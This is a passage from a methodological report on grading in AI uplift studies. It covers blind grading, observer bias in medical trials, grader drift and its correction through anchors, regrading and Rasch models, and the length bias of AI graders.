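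Some teams drop answers that graders can't agree on. In another of *STREAM*'s sample reports, graders exclude 7% of responses this way. This is reasonable when testing a model. But when comparing groups, it can bias the uplift if graders exclude more weak answers from one group than from the other, just as dropping rule-breakers can.

Researchers should write down all these rules, the rubric, the main outcome and any pass mark before they collect any data. An AI system may improve some aspects of an answer and not others, so anyone who chooses the definition of quality after seeing the results can make the uplift look larger or smaller. If the rubric is found to have a serious fault, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises reporting the results under both the original and the revised rubric.

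Studies that use a pass mark should show whether their findings depend on it. OpenAI treated an accuracy score of 8 out of 10 as a sign of concern and counted how many people reached it. It also published results for other pass marks, so readers could check whether the finding depended on choosing 8 over 7. The results at 7 and 8 were similar, and very few people scored 9 or 10 on most tasks.

### What medical trials show about unblinded assessors

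Blind grading means scoring an answer without knowing which group it came from. The best evidence of what happens without it comes from medical trials in which blinded and unblinded assessors judged the same outcome.

*Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) combined 21 trials, with 4,391 patients, that used both blind and unblinded assessors. Most outcomes required judgment, such as whether a wound had healed. The unblinded assessors exaggerated the benefit of treatment, measured as an odds ratio, by 36% on average (95% confidence interval 4% to 57%). They recorded fewer treatment failures than the blind assessors in both groups, but the gap was larger among treated patients (35%) than among controls (18%), which makes the error differential.

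Despite this bias, the two kinds of assessor agreed on 78% of patients in the median trial. Changing the verdict on about 3% of patients, or roughly one person in a study of 40, would typically have removed the bias.

A second review, *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2013), covered 16 trials that used rating scales, which are closer to the scores in an uplift study. In these trials, unblinded assessors inflated the effect by 0.23 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.06 to 0.40). With the invented study's standard deviation of 15 points, this would add about 3.5 points to an uplift of 5. The scales themselves were fairly reliable, with a median ICC of 0.82 in separate studies of five of them, above the suggested minimum of 0.70.

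Later research has made it less clear whether unblinded assessors bias trial results. *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020) compared trials that had blind assessors with trials of similar treatments that did not, and found no average difference for outcomes that required judgment. The ratio of the two kinds of result was 1.01 (95% credible interval 0.86 to 1.18), where 1 means no difference and anything lower means that unblinded trials exaggerated the benefit. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* also found no average effect of unblinded assessors on reports of harm in 858 drug trials.

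An average near zero may hide errors in both directions. *Association Between Risk-of-Bias Assessments and Results of Randomized Trials in Cochrane Reviews* concludes that when outcomes are subjective, a lack of blinding can bias results by an unpredictable amount and in an unpredictable direction. Trials with blind assessors may also differ from other trials in ways that mask the effect of blinding. Moustgaard and colleagues acknowledged this problem and advised researchers to keep using blinding.

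Comparisons within a trial are more convincing because blinded and unblinded assessors judge largely the same patients. But they come mostly from trials of surgery and other procedures, and the size of the bias is uncertain. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) pooled three reviews of such comparisons and found an average exaggeration of 14%, much less than 36%.

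None of these assessors graded text written with AI, so the figures are only a rough guide to uplift studies. They still support blind grading, which takes little effort when the answers are written documents. Researchers can't use them as a standard correction to subtract from an unblinded result, and according to *Blinding in Clinical Trials*, no analysis can reliably remove this kind of bias afterward.

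### How OpenAI scored its answers

In OpenAI's study, an expert from Gryphon Scientific with a doctorate in virology and more than ten years' experience scored the answers. A second outside expert confirmed the scores, and an AI model checked them again. Both experts graded blind. The 100 participants, five tasks and three expert-scored measures produced up to 1,500 scores.

With one main scorer, equal harshness toward everyone cancels out when the groups are compared. But if that scorer prefers one style of answer, the preference affects the whole study, and a second expert who only confirms scores may not notice it.

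Suppose an answer deserves 50 points and the first expert gives it 44. A second expert who scores it afresh might give it 50, which brings the average to 47 and shows that the two disagree. An expert who sees the 44 first may leave it as close enough, and the study would then record agreement while keeping the error. Asking a second expert to confirm scores can catch large mistakes, such as a missed page, but an agreement statistic calculated from confirmed scores means very little.

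In their 2012 review, Hróbjartsson and colleagues left out trials in which the blind and unblinded assessors could see each other's results. They also left out trials in which a committee ruled on clinicians' assessments, because such committees often know what the clinician decided.

Scoring every answer twice takes a lot of expert time, which is scarce if few people have the expertise and security clearance. The second expert can instead score a random fifth of the answers from each group without seeing the first scores, and confirm the first expert's scores for the rest. In OpenAI's study, this would have meant rescoring about 100 answers, enough to show a sizable difference between the experts. The AI check can't replace this, since an AI grader may be biased, for example toward long answers.

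### How AI-assisted answers give themselves away

Removing names and group labels doesn't always make grading blind, because after a few dozen answers a grader may recognize at a glance which ones were written with AI. OpenAI noticed that answers tended to be longer with GPT-4. Other signs of AI use might be tidy headings, nested lists, stock phrases or references to papers that don't exist. Control participants' answers may contain pasted web links and spelling mistakes.

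When a grader recognizes an answer as coming from the AI group, her opinion of AI affects how she scores it. If graders recognize half of the AI group's answers and give each 4 extra points, an uplift of 5 points is measured as 7. Graders who distrust chatbots would lower the measured uplift instead.

Length can also raise scores when nobody is guessing. Suppose a rubric lists 20 details worth 5 points each, and two participants both find 12 of them. The control participant writes down 10 and scores 50. The other pastes in the AI's full answer and scores 60. The 10-point difference reflects how much they wrote, and blind grading can't remove it because the grader is applying the rubric correctly.

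OpenAI had the same doubt about its completeness scores and called for further investigation. One way to do this could be to ask every participant, after they submit their answers, a few short questions about details they left out. If control participants can supply the missing details, part of the gap comes from how fully they wrote up what they knew. OpenAI also kept browsing records, but these are weaker evidence because participants may not have absorbed the pages they opened.

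Whether the unwritten details should count depends on whether the threat is a person carrying out her own plan, who can use what she remembers, or an accomplice who has only the document.

### Hiding the clues without damaging the answers

A study can report that its graders were blind without showing that the blinding worked. *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* examined 52 trials, including 18 in which assessors rated the participants. All 18 reported blind assessors, but five did not say how they kept them blind. *Telehealth in Informal Caregivers of Stroke Survivors* describes a pilot trial in which assessors guessed each participant's group as a test of the blinding. Their guesses were significantly associated with the real groups, perhaps because participants had inadvertently given clues.

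Graders in an uplift study can make the same guesses, but only after their scores are final, because asking earlier would encourage them to look for clues while grading. In the invented study, they would guess about 20 of the 40 answers correctly by chance. If the uplift were 5 points, they could get about 23 right by assuming that the better answers came from the AI group. If they get 32 right, something other than quality is almost certainly revealing which group the answers came from. Asking graders for their reasons may show what it is.

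A common answer template removes many of the clues to who used AI, because everyone fills in the same sections in the same order. But it also reminds control participants to include sections they might have forgotten. If the AI would have reminded the other group anyway, only the control group benefits. Its average might rise by 2 points, which would cut the measured uplift from 5 points to 3. Attackers don't get a template, so broad headings are safer than a detailed checklist.

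Length limits make answers look more alike and give participants less reason to paste in text. But if AI-assisted answers average 900 words and the others 400, a 500-word limit would mostly restrict the AI group and might remove details that would help someone carry out the plan. The AI group can also ask the chatbot to shorten their answers, while control participants have to shorten theirs themselves. Researchers should announce the limit before work begins, since trimming finished answers could cut off the last steps.

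Removing formatting is less intrusive if a simple program does it. The program can remove bold type, colors, unusual fonts and decorative symbols, but it should usually keep numbered steps, because a person following the plan needs to know the order. Rewriting all the answers in one style would hide more, but an editor, human or AI, may correct a mistake without noticing or make a precise instruction vague.

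Researchers can check the effect of these changes by giving the original answers to one set of graders and the edited versions to another, with each set grading answers from both study groups. If the uplift is 8 points on the originals and 5 on the edited versions, presentation may account for the other 3, although differences between the two sets of graders could also contribute. An expert can often tell whether the editing removed a bias or something useful by comparing both versions of the answers whose scores changed most.

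## Detecting and correcting grader drift

A grader may judge the fortieth answer by a different standard from the first, even if she doesn't know which group each answer came from. This is grader drift, and it can be a change in how severely she scores or in how she applies the rubric. It biases the measured uplift if one group's answers tend to be graded later than the other's, or if the change affects one group's answers more.

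### How the grading order changes the uplift

Suppose one person grades all 40 answers in the invented study and becomes 0.2 points harsher with each one. She scores the first answer correctly, the second 0.2 points too low, the third 0.4 points too low, and the last 7.8 points too low.

If she grades all the control answers first, the control group's average falls by 1.9 points, from 50 to 48.1, and the AI group's falls by 5.9 points, from 55 to 49.1. The measured uplift is then 1 point instead of 5. It shrinks by 4 points because the AI group's answers come 20 places later on average, and each place lowers the score by 0.2 points. If she had graded the AI group first, the measured uplift would have been 9 points.

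If the grader strictly alternates between the two groups, starting with a control answer, each AI-assisted answer is graded right after a control answer. Drift then lowers the control group's average score by 3.8 points and the AI group's by 4, so the measured uplift is 4.8 points instead of 5.

Shuffling the answers removes the bias on average, because each group is equally likely to be graded late. In any one shuffle, though, one group will be graded slightly later on average than the other. The positions 1 to 40 have a variance of 40 × 41 ÷ 12, or about 137, so the gap between the two groups' average positions has a standard deviation of √(137 × (1/20 + 1/20)), or 3.7 places. At 0.2 points per place, that is a chance error of about 0.74 points. This error is small compared with the differences between people, and raises the study's standard error only from 4.7 points to 4.8.

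Researchers can reduce the chance error further by shuffling in blocks of four, with two answers from each group in every block.

| Grading order | Average measured uplift | Standard deviation of the chance error from drift |
|---|---|---|
| All control answers first | 1 | 0 |
| Strict alternation, control first | 4.8 | 0 |
| Random order | 5 | 0.74 |
| Random order within blocks of four | 5 | 0.08 |

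Strict alternation is predictable, and a grader who works out that every second answer came from the AI group is no longer blind. Blocks of four are harder to predict, especially if the graders don't know how the researchers made the list.

A larger sample reduces the error from drift only if the answers are graded in random order. If a grader's standards shift by 8 points between the first answer and the last, however many there are, grading the control group first biases the comparison by about 4 points with either 40 answers or 400. With random order, the chance error from drift falls from 0.74 points with 40 answers to 0.23 with 400.

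### The forms drift can take

The grader in this example becomes steadily harsher toward everybody, but graders can also become more lenient, and it's hard to predict which will happen. Yeates, Moult and colleagues (2022), in *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects*, note that examiners of medical students are often unsure what score to give and reluctant to fail someone when in doubt. They may become harsher as they gain confidence. Tiredness could have either effect. *The sights and insights of examiners in objective structured clinical examinations*, a review of research on these examiners, reports that fatigue has been used to explain both lower marks late in the day and higher ones, which are attributed to tired examiners overlooking mistakes.

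Some graders give scores closer to the middle of the scale as they go on. Suppose that in the second half of the session the grader moves every score a fifth of the way toward 50. Control answers still average 50, but the AI group's late answers average 54 instead of 55. If half of each group's answers are graded late, the measured uplift is 4.5 points instead of 5. Shuffling doesn't correct this, because the drift narrows the gap between good and bad late answers in any order.

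Shuffling also fails when a grader starts taking shortcuts that favor one group. After 20 answers she may stop checking every item in the rubric and start rewarding tidy headings. If this adds 4 points to each AI-group answer she grades from then on and nothing to the control group's, and she grades half of the AI group's answers after the change, the measured uplift rises from 5 points to 7.

Graders also learn from the answers they read. For example, a rubric may omit a valid way to restore a crashed server. The grader marks the method wrong in the third answer, sees it again in the fifteenth, looks it up and accepts it from then on. Her later scores are more accurate, but the third participant has still lost points. If control participants use the unlisted method more often than participants with AI, the error lowers the control group's average more, even if she grades the answers in random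 order.

In a contrast effect, an answer's score depends on the answers just before it, so an average answer looks weak after an excellent one. Suppose the true uplift from AI is 5 points, and a grader adds half a point to any answer that follows a control answer and subtracts half a point from any answer that follows an AI-assisted one. If the two groups' answers strictly alternate, nearly every control answer loses half a point and every AI-assisted answer gains half a point, so the measured uplift is about 6 points. In random order, both groups' answers follow control and AI-assisted answers about equally often, so the measured uplift stays close to 5.

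Scores can change within an afternoon as graders tire or judge each answer against the ones they have just read. Over several weeks, graders may also forget how they agreed to apply a rule, or discuss the answers with colleagues. A two-week gap between grading one group and grading the other can bias the comparison as much as a long session can. When grading has to begin before all the participants have finished, each batch should contain the same share of AI-assisted answers.

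### Drift in clinical exams

Researchers have measured drift most carefully in examinations. Medical schools use the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), in which candidates rotate through short practical tests called stations. The examiner at each station scores one candidate after another, much as a grader works through a pile of answers.

McLaughlin, Ainslie and colleagues (2009), in *The effect of differential rater function over time (DRIFT)*, studied 14 resident doctors at ten 12-minute stations. Scores rose by 0.88 percentage points with each time slot (95% confidence interval 0.38 to 1.38), or about 8 points from the first slot to the tenth. They rose by 1.24 points per slot at difficult stations and 0.52 at easier ones, which would make sense if tired examiners were missing mistakes. Leaving out the first two stations didn't remove the trend, so a short warm-up period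 doesn't explain it.

Hope and Cameron found the opposite in *The sights and insights of examiners*. The last students in their study at a station scored 3.27% lower than the first, and two students who failed would probably have passed if examined in the morning. *DRIFT happens, sometimes* (2019) found significant drift in only one of 228 cases, each covering one examiner's scoring, across five sittings of a 12-station exam. It suggests that examiner training may have kept the rate low.

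None of these three studies can rule out that the candidates changed. Doctors may improve as they move from station to station, and later students may have heard from earlier ones what to expect. *Gaining an advantage by sitting an OSCE after your peers*, a study of 1,505 final-year students, found that weaker students were more likely to pass if they took the exam later.

Yeates and colleagues tested for drift by showing examiners the same performances at different times. In an exam at Keele University in England, examiners used tablets to watch videos of students between live candidates. Half of the examiners were meant to see videos A and B early and C and D late, and the other half the reverse. The analysis covered 157 scores from 38 examiners, on a scale from 6 to 27. The videos averaged 19.9 points when they were among an examiner's first eight performances and 18.6 when they came later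 (p < 0.001).

That difference is 0.35 standard deviations. In the invented study, it would be about 5 points between the first and second halves of the queue, slightly more than the 4 points in the worked example. Grading all the control answers first would then erase the whole uplift.

Yeates and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the evidence. Across all the exam scores, live and video, they found only a slight downward trend that chance could explain (p = 0.09). They suspect that differences between live candidates hid a small effect, but call the finding tentative. The examiners also knew when they were watching a video. I still find the video result more persuasive as evidence about graders, because the performances could not have changed.

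The same study found no contrast effect. Videos averaged 19.5 points after stronger candidates and 18.9 after weaker ones. A contrast effect would have produced the opposite pattern, and the difference was well within chance. Earlier experiments, mostly on workplace assessments, had found contrast effects of about 0.6 standard deviations. The candidates at Keele may have been too similar to produce a contrast effect. Answers would vary more in an uplift study that mixes beginners with experts, so contrast could still affect its scores.

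### Drift in essays and code

Written exams are closer to the plans and reports in an uplift study, and the average drift in them seems to be small. *Changes in the severity of marking*, a 2009 report from the University of Bristol, analyzed quality checks from a national English writing test. Markers scored work for which an expert panel had already agreed "true" marks. On the longer writing task, their severity didn't change significantly. On the shorter one, new markers were 0.9 of a mark too harsh at first and experienced markers were 0.4 too harsh. By the fifth check, the new markers had become half a mark more lenient and the experienced ones a quarter of a mark more lenient.

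This drift made the scores more accurate. A researcher who assumed the first scores were right because the markers had just been trained would have adjusted the later scores in the wrong direction.

The markers knew these were checks and that they could lose their jobs if they did badly, so their ordinary marking may have been less careful. Individual markers may also differ from the average. Leckie and Baird (2011), in *Rater effects on essay scoring*, found that new markers, experienced markers and team leaders were about equally accurate, but that individual markers' accuracy varied significantly over time.

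An individual grader's drift matters more in an uplift study than in a national exam. If an exam has a hundred markers and some become harsher while others become more lenient, the changes partly cancel out. OpenAI's study had one main scorer, so any drift in that person's scoring would have fully affected the results.

*How Consistent Are Humans When Grading Programming Assignments?* (Messer, Brown and colleagues, 2025) shows how much one person's grading standards can vary. The researchers paid 28 students at King's College London, most of whom had never graded before, to grade two batches of 20 assignments, two weeks apart. The second batch secretly included one assignment from the first. On a 14-step scale from F to A++, a grader's two grades for that assignment differed by an average of 1.79 steps for correctness, 1.57 for documentation, 1.36 for readability and 1.25 for elegance.

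In interviews, 24 of the 28 graders said they had graded consistently. Only two gave the repeated assignment the same grades on all four measures, and one of them had noticed the repeat and failed both copies for plagiarism. Twenty said they had reviewed their own work, but this didn't make them consistent.

These figures measure inconsistency, which may or may not be drift. If half of the graders raised their grade by two steps and the other half lowered it by two, the average gap would be two steps even though the group had not become harsher or more lenient. Each grader had only one repeated assignment, so Messer and colleagues could not distinguish a lasting change in someone's standards from a passing one. Their graders were also much less experienced than the specialists who score biology or cyber tasks.

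Graders' standards can also change between studies. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) followed the graders of a national English exam from 2002 to 2014 and found that a grader's severity one year poorly predicted their severity the next. The effect on students can still be small. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* describes essay scores that drifted in both directions, with a cumulative effect of less than one point on scales of 432 to 582 points. The company sells test scoring, so it has an interest in finding that drift has little effect. Because a grader's severity can change from year to year, researchers planning an uplift study have reason to recalibrate returning graders rather than rely on their past record.

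### Anchor answers and repeated grading

The simplest check for drift is to plot each score against the answer's position in the grading queue. If the order is random, the quality of the answers shouldn't rise or fall along the queue, so a slope suggests that the grader's scoring has changed. Researchers should plot the two groups separately, since a grader who starts using a shortcut that favors AI-assisted answers may produce a slope in only one group.

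In a small study, this plot will miss a lot of drift, because the variation in participants' scores can hide even a drift of 8 points. Repeated or pre-scored answers are better for detecting drift because their quality is fixed. That may be why Yeates and colleagues found drift in the videos but no significant trend in the exam as a whole.

Researchers can detect drift by mixing anchor answers, which have agreed scores, in with the answers being graded. If a grader gives an anchor with an agreed score of 60 a 59 early on, then gives a similar anchor a 52 near the end, she has probably become harsher. Researchers can also ask her at the end to regrade some answers she graded early on, without showing her the original scores.

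The table compares these methods for the grader who becomes 0.2 points harsher per answer. In this example, her score for any one answer also varies at random, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The true drift over 40 answers is 8 points, so a method with a standard error of 8 points would often fail to detect it.

| Method | Extra answers to grade | Standard error of the estimated drift |
|---|---|---|
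| Trend in the study's own scores | 0 | 8.7 |
| Five anchors, one every ten answers | 5 | 6.3 |
| Four anchors at the start and four at the end | 8 | 3.5 |
| Ten early answers regraded at the end | 10 | 2.2 |

Regrading ten answers gives the most precise estimate here and doesn't require agreed scores beforehand. But it shows only that the grader changed, not whether her early or late scores were better. Only an outside standard can show that, such as the expert marks in the English test. Anchors placed only at the start and end also give little information about the grading in between. A study of this size could sensibly combine regraded answers with a few well-spaced anchors.

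Several experts should score the anchors independently before the main grading starts. The anchors should cover the whole range of quality, or a drift toward middling scores will go unnoticed. They should also include answers written with and without AI. If a grader becomes 4 points harsher only on AI-assisted answers, the measured uplift will fall, but anchors written without AI will show no drift.

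Graders shouldn't be able to recognize an anchor. In the programming study, six of the 28 graders noticed the repeated assignment even after two weeks. The researchers had warned everyone, as a cover story, that near-duplicates might occur. A grader who sees the same answer twice in one afternoon is more likely to remember it and repeat her first score, which would hide the drift. Researchers can avoid repeats by copying the Keele design, in which half of the graders get anchors A and B early and C and D late, and the other half get the reverse.

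For long grading jobs, a control chart, a tool from factory quality control, makes the anchors easier to monitor. Researchers plot the grader's error on each anchor in order and draw limits around zero. If random error has a standard deviation of 5 points, limits at plus and minus 10 would give a false alarm on about one anchor in 20. They would also miss most slow drift, so a second rule for runs of errors on the same side of zero is useful. Five in a row would happen by chance only once in 16 times.

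It is unclear how many published uplift studies have checked for drift. OpenAI's second expert, who only confirmed scores, would probably have missed a gradual change of a few points, because each score would look reasonable on its own. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a random grading order, calibration sessions and monitoring for drift, but doesn't specify a monitoring method or how much drift is acceptable. Readers need the grading order and the anchor results to judge a study's scores, and both would fit in a short appendix.

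### The many-facet Rasch model

When several graders each score some of the answers, a low score may reflect a weak answer, a hard task or a harsh grader. Exam researchers often separate these with the many-facet Rasch model, which suits ratings with a few ordered levels, such as 0 to 4 points for each step of a plan:

**ln(Pₖ ÷ Pₖ₋₁) = B − D − C − Fₖ**

Pₖ is the probability that the grader gives a rating of *k*, and Pₖ₋₁ is the probability of the rating just below it. B is the participant's ability, D is the difficulty of the task or rubric item, and C is the grader's severity. Fₖ is the difficulty of getting from a rating of *k* − 1 to *k*. The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds of the higher rating, so all the terms on the right are on one scale.

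For example, if B is 1, D and C are 0, and Fₖ is 0.5, the right side is 0.5. The odds of the higher rating are then e^0.5, or about 1.65 to 1. With a harsher grader, whose C is 0.5, the right side is 0 and the two ratings are equally likely.

The basic model treats severity as fixed. To allow for drift, researchers can add a time term:

**ln(Pₖ ÷ Pₖ₋₁) = B − D − (C + T × t) − Fₖ**

Here *t* is the number of answers the grader has already scored, and T is the change in her severity with each one. A positive T means she is becoming harsher. If T is 0.0125, her severity rises by 0.5 over 40 answers, and the odds in the example fall from 1.65:1 to 1:1. Each grader needs her own T, because one may become harsher while another becomes more lenient.

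*Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time* (Myford and Wolfe, 2009) applied this kind of model to essays from a 2002 Advanced Placement English exam, which American high school students take for college credit. Some graders became more or less accurate as scoring went on, and others changed how they used the levels of the scale. A single T would miss both kinds of change, so researchers need to check for them separately.

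Some forms of drift are hard to find even with the right model. In *Detecting differential rater functioning over time (DRIFT)*, Wolfe, Moulder and Myford tested their methods on simulated scores with known drift. They could usually identify graders who became harsher or more lenient, or who began scoring closer to the middle of the scale, if the change was at least moderate. They were much less successful at detecting practice and fatigue effects, with a better than even chance only when the effects were very large.

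The model also needs overlap between graders. If grader A scores only the control group and grader B only the AI group, no statistical method can distinguish a harsh grader from a weak group. Yeates applied the model to a clinical exam in which each student met only one group of examiners. The examiner groups' average scores differed by up to 8.6% before adjustment and 4.4% after. Without students in common, such an adjustment depends heavily on assumptions about how similar the students were. If two graders scored the same fifth of the answers, the model would rely much less on those assumptions.

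Eckes used the model on a German language exam and found that graders differed strongly in severity and were less consistent across rubric criteria than across candidates. A grader may, for example, be strict about accuracy and generous about completeness. Researchers can let severity vary by criterion, but each added term needs more data, and 40 participants don't provide much. For the invented study's scores from 0 to 100, an ordinary regression with terms for group, grader and position would be easier to fit and explain.

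### Breaks, recalibration and the order of tasks

Shorter sessions are a precaution against fatigue, but there is little basis for any particular limit. In the study by McLaughlin and colleagues, scores rose by about 8 points over ten stations that took only two hours, so a half-day limit would not have prevented the rise. Researchers can use the pilot to see how long graders take and when their anchor errors begin to grow, then set the limit below that point.

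Breaks should fall between complete blocks, so that the answers graded before and after each break include equal numbers from each group. A grader may be more lenient after lunch than before it. If lunch comes after the last control answer, the added leniency becomes part of the measured uplift.

In recalibration, graders score a few practice answers, compare their scores with the agreed ones and reread the rubric. Recalibrating at the start of every session brings graders back to a common standard, but it can also cause a sudden jump in severity. Unlike hidden anchors, the practice answers come with feedback, so researchers can't reuse them later to test the same graders.

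Many projects calibrate graders only at the beginning. In *Quantifying Psychological Sophistication of Malicious Emails* (Longtchi, Montañez Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024), four graders scored 1,036 emails after repeated rounds of calibration. This is good preparation, but graders can still drift over a thousand emails. Training also doesn't always teach graders to use the full scale. *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations* describes six examiners in Tanzania who trained for three days and still often rated excellent performances as average. Training should therefore include very good and very bad practice answers.

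Sometimes recalibration shows that a rule was unclear. If researchers change the rule, they have to apply the new version to the answers already graded. In the programming study, some assignments wouldn't run because the researchers had accidentally added extra files. They noticed early in the first batch and told the graders to delete the files and regrade the affected work, but some apparently didn't. One assignment received an A+, an A and two Fs. A safer procedure is to list every affected answer and return it to the grading queue.

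If participants complete several tasks, graders should usually score everyone's answers to one task before starting the next. They then have only one rubric in mind, and a participant's strong first answer is less likely to influence the score for the second. But grading 40 answers to the same question is monotonous, and graders may start to take shortcuts.

Researchers should reshuffle the answers for each task. Otherwise, a participant near the end of the list will face the harshest grading every time. With five tasks and the same drift in each, reshuffling cuts the chance error in the average score from 0.74 points to 0.33.

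### Regrading or correcting the scores

The Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* lists the usual responses when graders do badly on pre-scored answers: retraining them, rescoring their work or dismissing them. Researchers can also correct the scores statistically afterward, which is cheaper but can make a small study's result much less precise.

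In the worst order, the grader scored all the control answers first. The standard error of the uplift is then 5 points, including her random variation of 5 points per answer. The table shows the options for removing the 4-point bias, assuming her severity rose in a straight line and affected both groups alike.

| Remedy | Average measured uplift | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the scores alone | 1 | 5.0 |
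| Correct using the trend in the study's own scores | 5 | 10.0 |
| Correct using five anchors, one every ten answers | 5 | 5.9 |
| Correct using ten control answers regraded at the end | 5 | 5.0 |
| Regrade all 40 answers in random blocks of four | 5 | 5.0 |

Correcting for drift using the study's own scores doubles the standard error, which makes the study about as informative as one with 10 participants. Nearly all the work graded late came from the AI group, so the regression can barely separate the effect of the AI from the effect of grading position. If the grading order had been random, adding a position term would have barely increased the standard error.

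Regrading ten answers and correcting the rest takes a quarter of the work of regrading all 40, but it depends on the grader's standards drifting at a steady rate. Suppose they instead became 4 points stricter overnight, between the last control answer and the first AI-assisted one, and were otherwise stable. The measured uplift is again 1. The ten regraded answers come out 4 points lower, which becomes 0.1 points per answer in a straight-line correction. This adds 20 × 0.1 = 2 points to the measured uplift, giving 3 instead of the true 5.

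Correction also can't restore information that the grader never recorded. If she stopped checking the rubric halfway through, two answers with the same score may deserve very different ones, and adding 4 points to both won't separate them. If she started giving scores closer to the middle of the scale, stretching the late scores back out magnifies her random errors along with the real differences. In these cases someone has to read the answers again.

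Regrading 40 answers at half an hour each takes 20 hours, which is much less work than recruiting and supervising 40 experts. Regrading makes sense whenever one group's answers were mostly graded first, the drift affected the groups differently, or it is unclear how the drift changed over time. A statistical correction is more defensible when there are thousands of answers, many anchors and a random grading order.

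If the answers were graded in random order and the drift affected everyone alike, the average uplift needs no correction, but pass rates still might. The grader in the worked example scores answers an average of 3.9 points too low. With a pass mark of 60, this lowers the share who pass from about 25% to 18% in the control group and from 37% to 28% in the AI group. A developer whose safety threshold depends on how many people reach a fixed score would underestimate the risk. Regrading every answer within about 8 points of the pass mark, from both groups, would correct most of the wrong pass or fail results.

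Researchers should decide before grading starts how large an anchor error will trigger regrading and which answers will be regraded. Otherwise they may be tempted to regrade only when they dislike the result. Whoever regrades has to score answers from both groups, in a new random order, without seeing the old scores. If a second grader takes over, she should regrade the whole set, because if she scores only the late answers, they may be graded more harshly or leniently than the rest.

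## Using AI graders as a check on human graders

An AI grader doesn't get tired, and if researchers start a new session for every answer, it can't compare an answer with earlier ones. This means its standards can't drift as it works through the answers, and contrast effects can't arise. Researchers can run all 40 answers in the invented study through it several times, in any order, and compare the scores with a human grader's. But an AI grader can make the same mistake every time, and that mistake may favor one group.

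### Finding human drift with AI scores

Suppose an AI grader's scores differ from the correct ones at random, with a standard deviation of 8 points. It is less accurate on any one answer than the human grader in the drift example, but it can still help reveal her drift. Researchers subtract its score for each answer from hers and plot the difference against the answer's position in her queue. This removes the variation in answer quality, which reduces the standard error of the estimated drift from 8.7 points using her scores alone to 5.2. Regrading ten early answers is still much more precise but takes more of an expert's time.

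The comparison works only if the human grader graded the answers in random order. If she graded all the control answers first, and the AI grader gave AI-assisted answers 5 points too many, she would seem to have become harsher even if her standards had never changed.

Repeated scoring makes the AI's scores steadier. *Long-Form Tasks* (Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink) describes a method from the UK AI Security Institute in which an AI grader scores each answer ten times and researchers use the median. But repetition doesn't remove a bias that is the same in every run. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 models at choosing the better of two answers. Two of the models were highly consistent from run to run but often favored an answer because of its position. One of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, favored one position 62.5% of the time, although every pair appeared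 in both orders. Scoring answers one at a time avoids this bias.

### Why a preference for long answers inflates uplift

AI-assisted answers tend to be longer, as OpenAI found in its GPT-4 study, so a grader that rewards length favors the AI group. For example, if an AI grader gave everyone 3 points too many, plus 1 point for every 100 words, the 3 points wouldn't change the difference between the groups, but the points for length would favor the group with longer answers.

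| Group | Average length | Correct average | AI grader's average | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | 400 words | 50 | 57 | +7 |
| AI group | 900 words | 55 | 67 | +12 |
| **Uplift** | | **5** | **10** | **+5** |

The measured uplift is 10 points, double the true one. If researchers noticed only that the AI grader was 9.5 points too generous on average and subtracted 9.5 from every score, the measured uplift would still be 10. A high correlation between the AI grader's scores and expert scores wouldn't rule out this problem.

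### The Gap Inc. experiment

*Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 388 employees of the retailer Gap Inc. Everyone had Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, so the study didn't measure uplift, but it shows what can happen when an AI grades written work. In the first task, pairs of employees had 30 minutes to write a one-page plan for adopting AI. Half the pairs worked however they liked, and the other half had to follow a set procedure for using Copilot together. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini graded every plan three times on a 22-point scale, and the researchers used the median score.

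The scores correlated with word count (0.65). Pairs who worked as they liked wrote 740 words on average and scored 15.6 points, while pairs who followed the procedure wrote 454 words and scored 10.7. Adjusting for length cut the difference from 4.96 points to 3.34.

That adjustment may remove too much. The rubric awarded points for each opportunity and risk in the plan, up to three of each, so some longer plans probably deserved their higher scores. A better test is to pad some answers with sentences that add nothing and see whether their scores rise.

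Eight trained people also graded a sample of documents from this task and a second writing task, without knowing the AI's scores or which group each writer was in. For the 61 documents that two people scored, the AI's scores were on average 4.9 points higher than the humans', on scales of 20 and 22 points. In the second task, the AI gave 68% of all documents full marks. Scores this high can hide uplift, because a better document can't score above full marks.

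However, the human scores were a weak standard. Their intraclass correlation was 0.47, below the suggested minimum of 0.70, which points to an unclear rubric as well as an imperfect AI grader.

The gap between AI and human scores did not differ significantly between the two experimental groups (p = 0.18 for the first task and 0.12 for the second). Farach and colleagues concluded that the AI's lenient grading had not distorted their comparison. That conclusion is too strong, because there were only 61 documents, or about 15 per task in each group, and the test could easily have missed a sizable difference.

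Other tests of length preference gave different results. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between an answer's extra length and a model's choice, at most 0.011 for any of the 21 models. The models included GPT-4o-mini, the grader at Gap. Choosing between two answers is a different task from scoring one against a rubric, which may explain some of the difference. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that some models preferred expanded answers, a Claude model preferred shorter ones and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. Researchers therefore have to test the model they plan to use, with their own rubric.

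### Mistakes that fluent answers can hide

A plan can contain every expected heading and still fail because of one mistake. Suppose a fatal error should lower a plan's score by 40 points, but the AI grader misses it every time. If four of the 20 AI-assisted plans and one of the 20 control plans contain such an error, the AI group's average will be 8 points too high and the control group's 2 points too high. The study would then measure a true uplift of 5 points as 11.

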